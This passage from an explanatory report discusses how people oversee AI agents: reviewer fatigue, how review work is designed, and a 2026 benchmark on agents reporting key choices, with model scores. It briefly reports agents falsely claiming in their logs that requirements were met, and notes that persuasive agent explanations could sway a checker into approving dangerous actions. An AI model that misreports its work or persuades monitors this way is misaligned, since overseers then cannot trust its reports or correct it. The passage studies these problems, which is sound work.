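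Breaks and shorter shifts should help with fatigue, but the testers' results suggest that even if a break fully restored their early catch rate, they would still miss about 83% of the dangerous commands. Rotating people between assisted and unassisted work is a plausible way to keep them able to do the job themselves, though it gives up some of the time that the agent saves. Mitchell and colleagues support rotation with research on other kinds of automation.

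The work could also be more rewarding. The graders in the workshops wanted to start with the answers the AI was least sure of, "where they need me most". Two groups removed the accept/reject decision for each test so that people wouldn't feel obliged to regrade everything. One of them also added a board for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Faas and colleagues turned such ideas into twelve considerations for designers, including variety, a clear role and contact with other overseers. They didn't test whether any of these helps people catch more errors. Starting with the least certain answers helps only if the AI tends to be less sure of the answers it gets wrong.

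### Reporting the choices that matter

An agent could also report the few choices that affect the result, so that nobody has to search the log for them. For the business trip, it might tell the clerk that it used the exchange rate from the day of booking and left out a taxi fare with no receipt. The obvious way to pick these choices out of everything the agent did is to use another language model.

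Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark of software projects, with three parts of 100 examples each, to test how well models can do this. In one part, the researchers removed requirements from a project's description, and the model had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text didn't specify. In another, they changed what the code did without making its existing tests fail. The third used real conversations in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The model saw only the conversation before the objection and had to identify the choice that needed the user's attention.

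The researchers tested eight models, first with the raw material and then with a method that sorts the evidence into activities and links related ones. The table gives scores for four of the models, from 0 to 1, for how closely their answers matched the right choice in the real conversations.

| Model | Raw material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.443 | 0.518 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.420 | 0.505 |
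| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 | 0.480 |

Organising the evidence usually helped, but even the best score was only a little above half. For three of the models, the researchers also compared shorter and longer conversations. Given the raw material, these models cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in about 67% of the shortest examples and 42% of the longest, so they too had more trouble with long runs. The real conversations include only choices that a user eventually noticed. Choices that nobody noticed may be harder to find, and a report would be most useful for those.

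A report on an agent's work needs reliable evidence. In the Microsoft studies, the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed so in its log, even if this was false, and they suspect that the green check marks contributed to people's misplaced confidence. Sun and colleagues link each finding to the code, the messages or the results of the agent's actions, so that a person can check it. Anthropic's checker goes further and ignores the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a dangerous action.

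Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the plan called for both accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases found) without indicating which mattered more. In another, an apparent improvement came from testing a model on data that had leaked into its training. Codex disclosed the problem in all five cases with the method and in none without it. Five chosen cases can't show how often the method would work, and the study didn't test whether users make better decisions with such reports. The third Microsoft study tested a display that listed the agent's assumptions. Participants liked the list but caught the same number of wrong answers with and without it.
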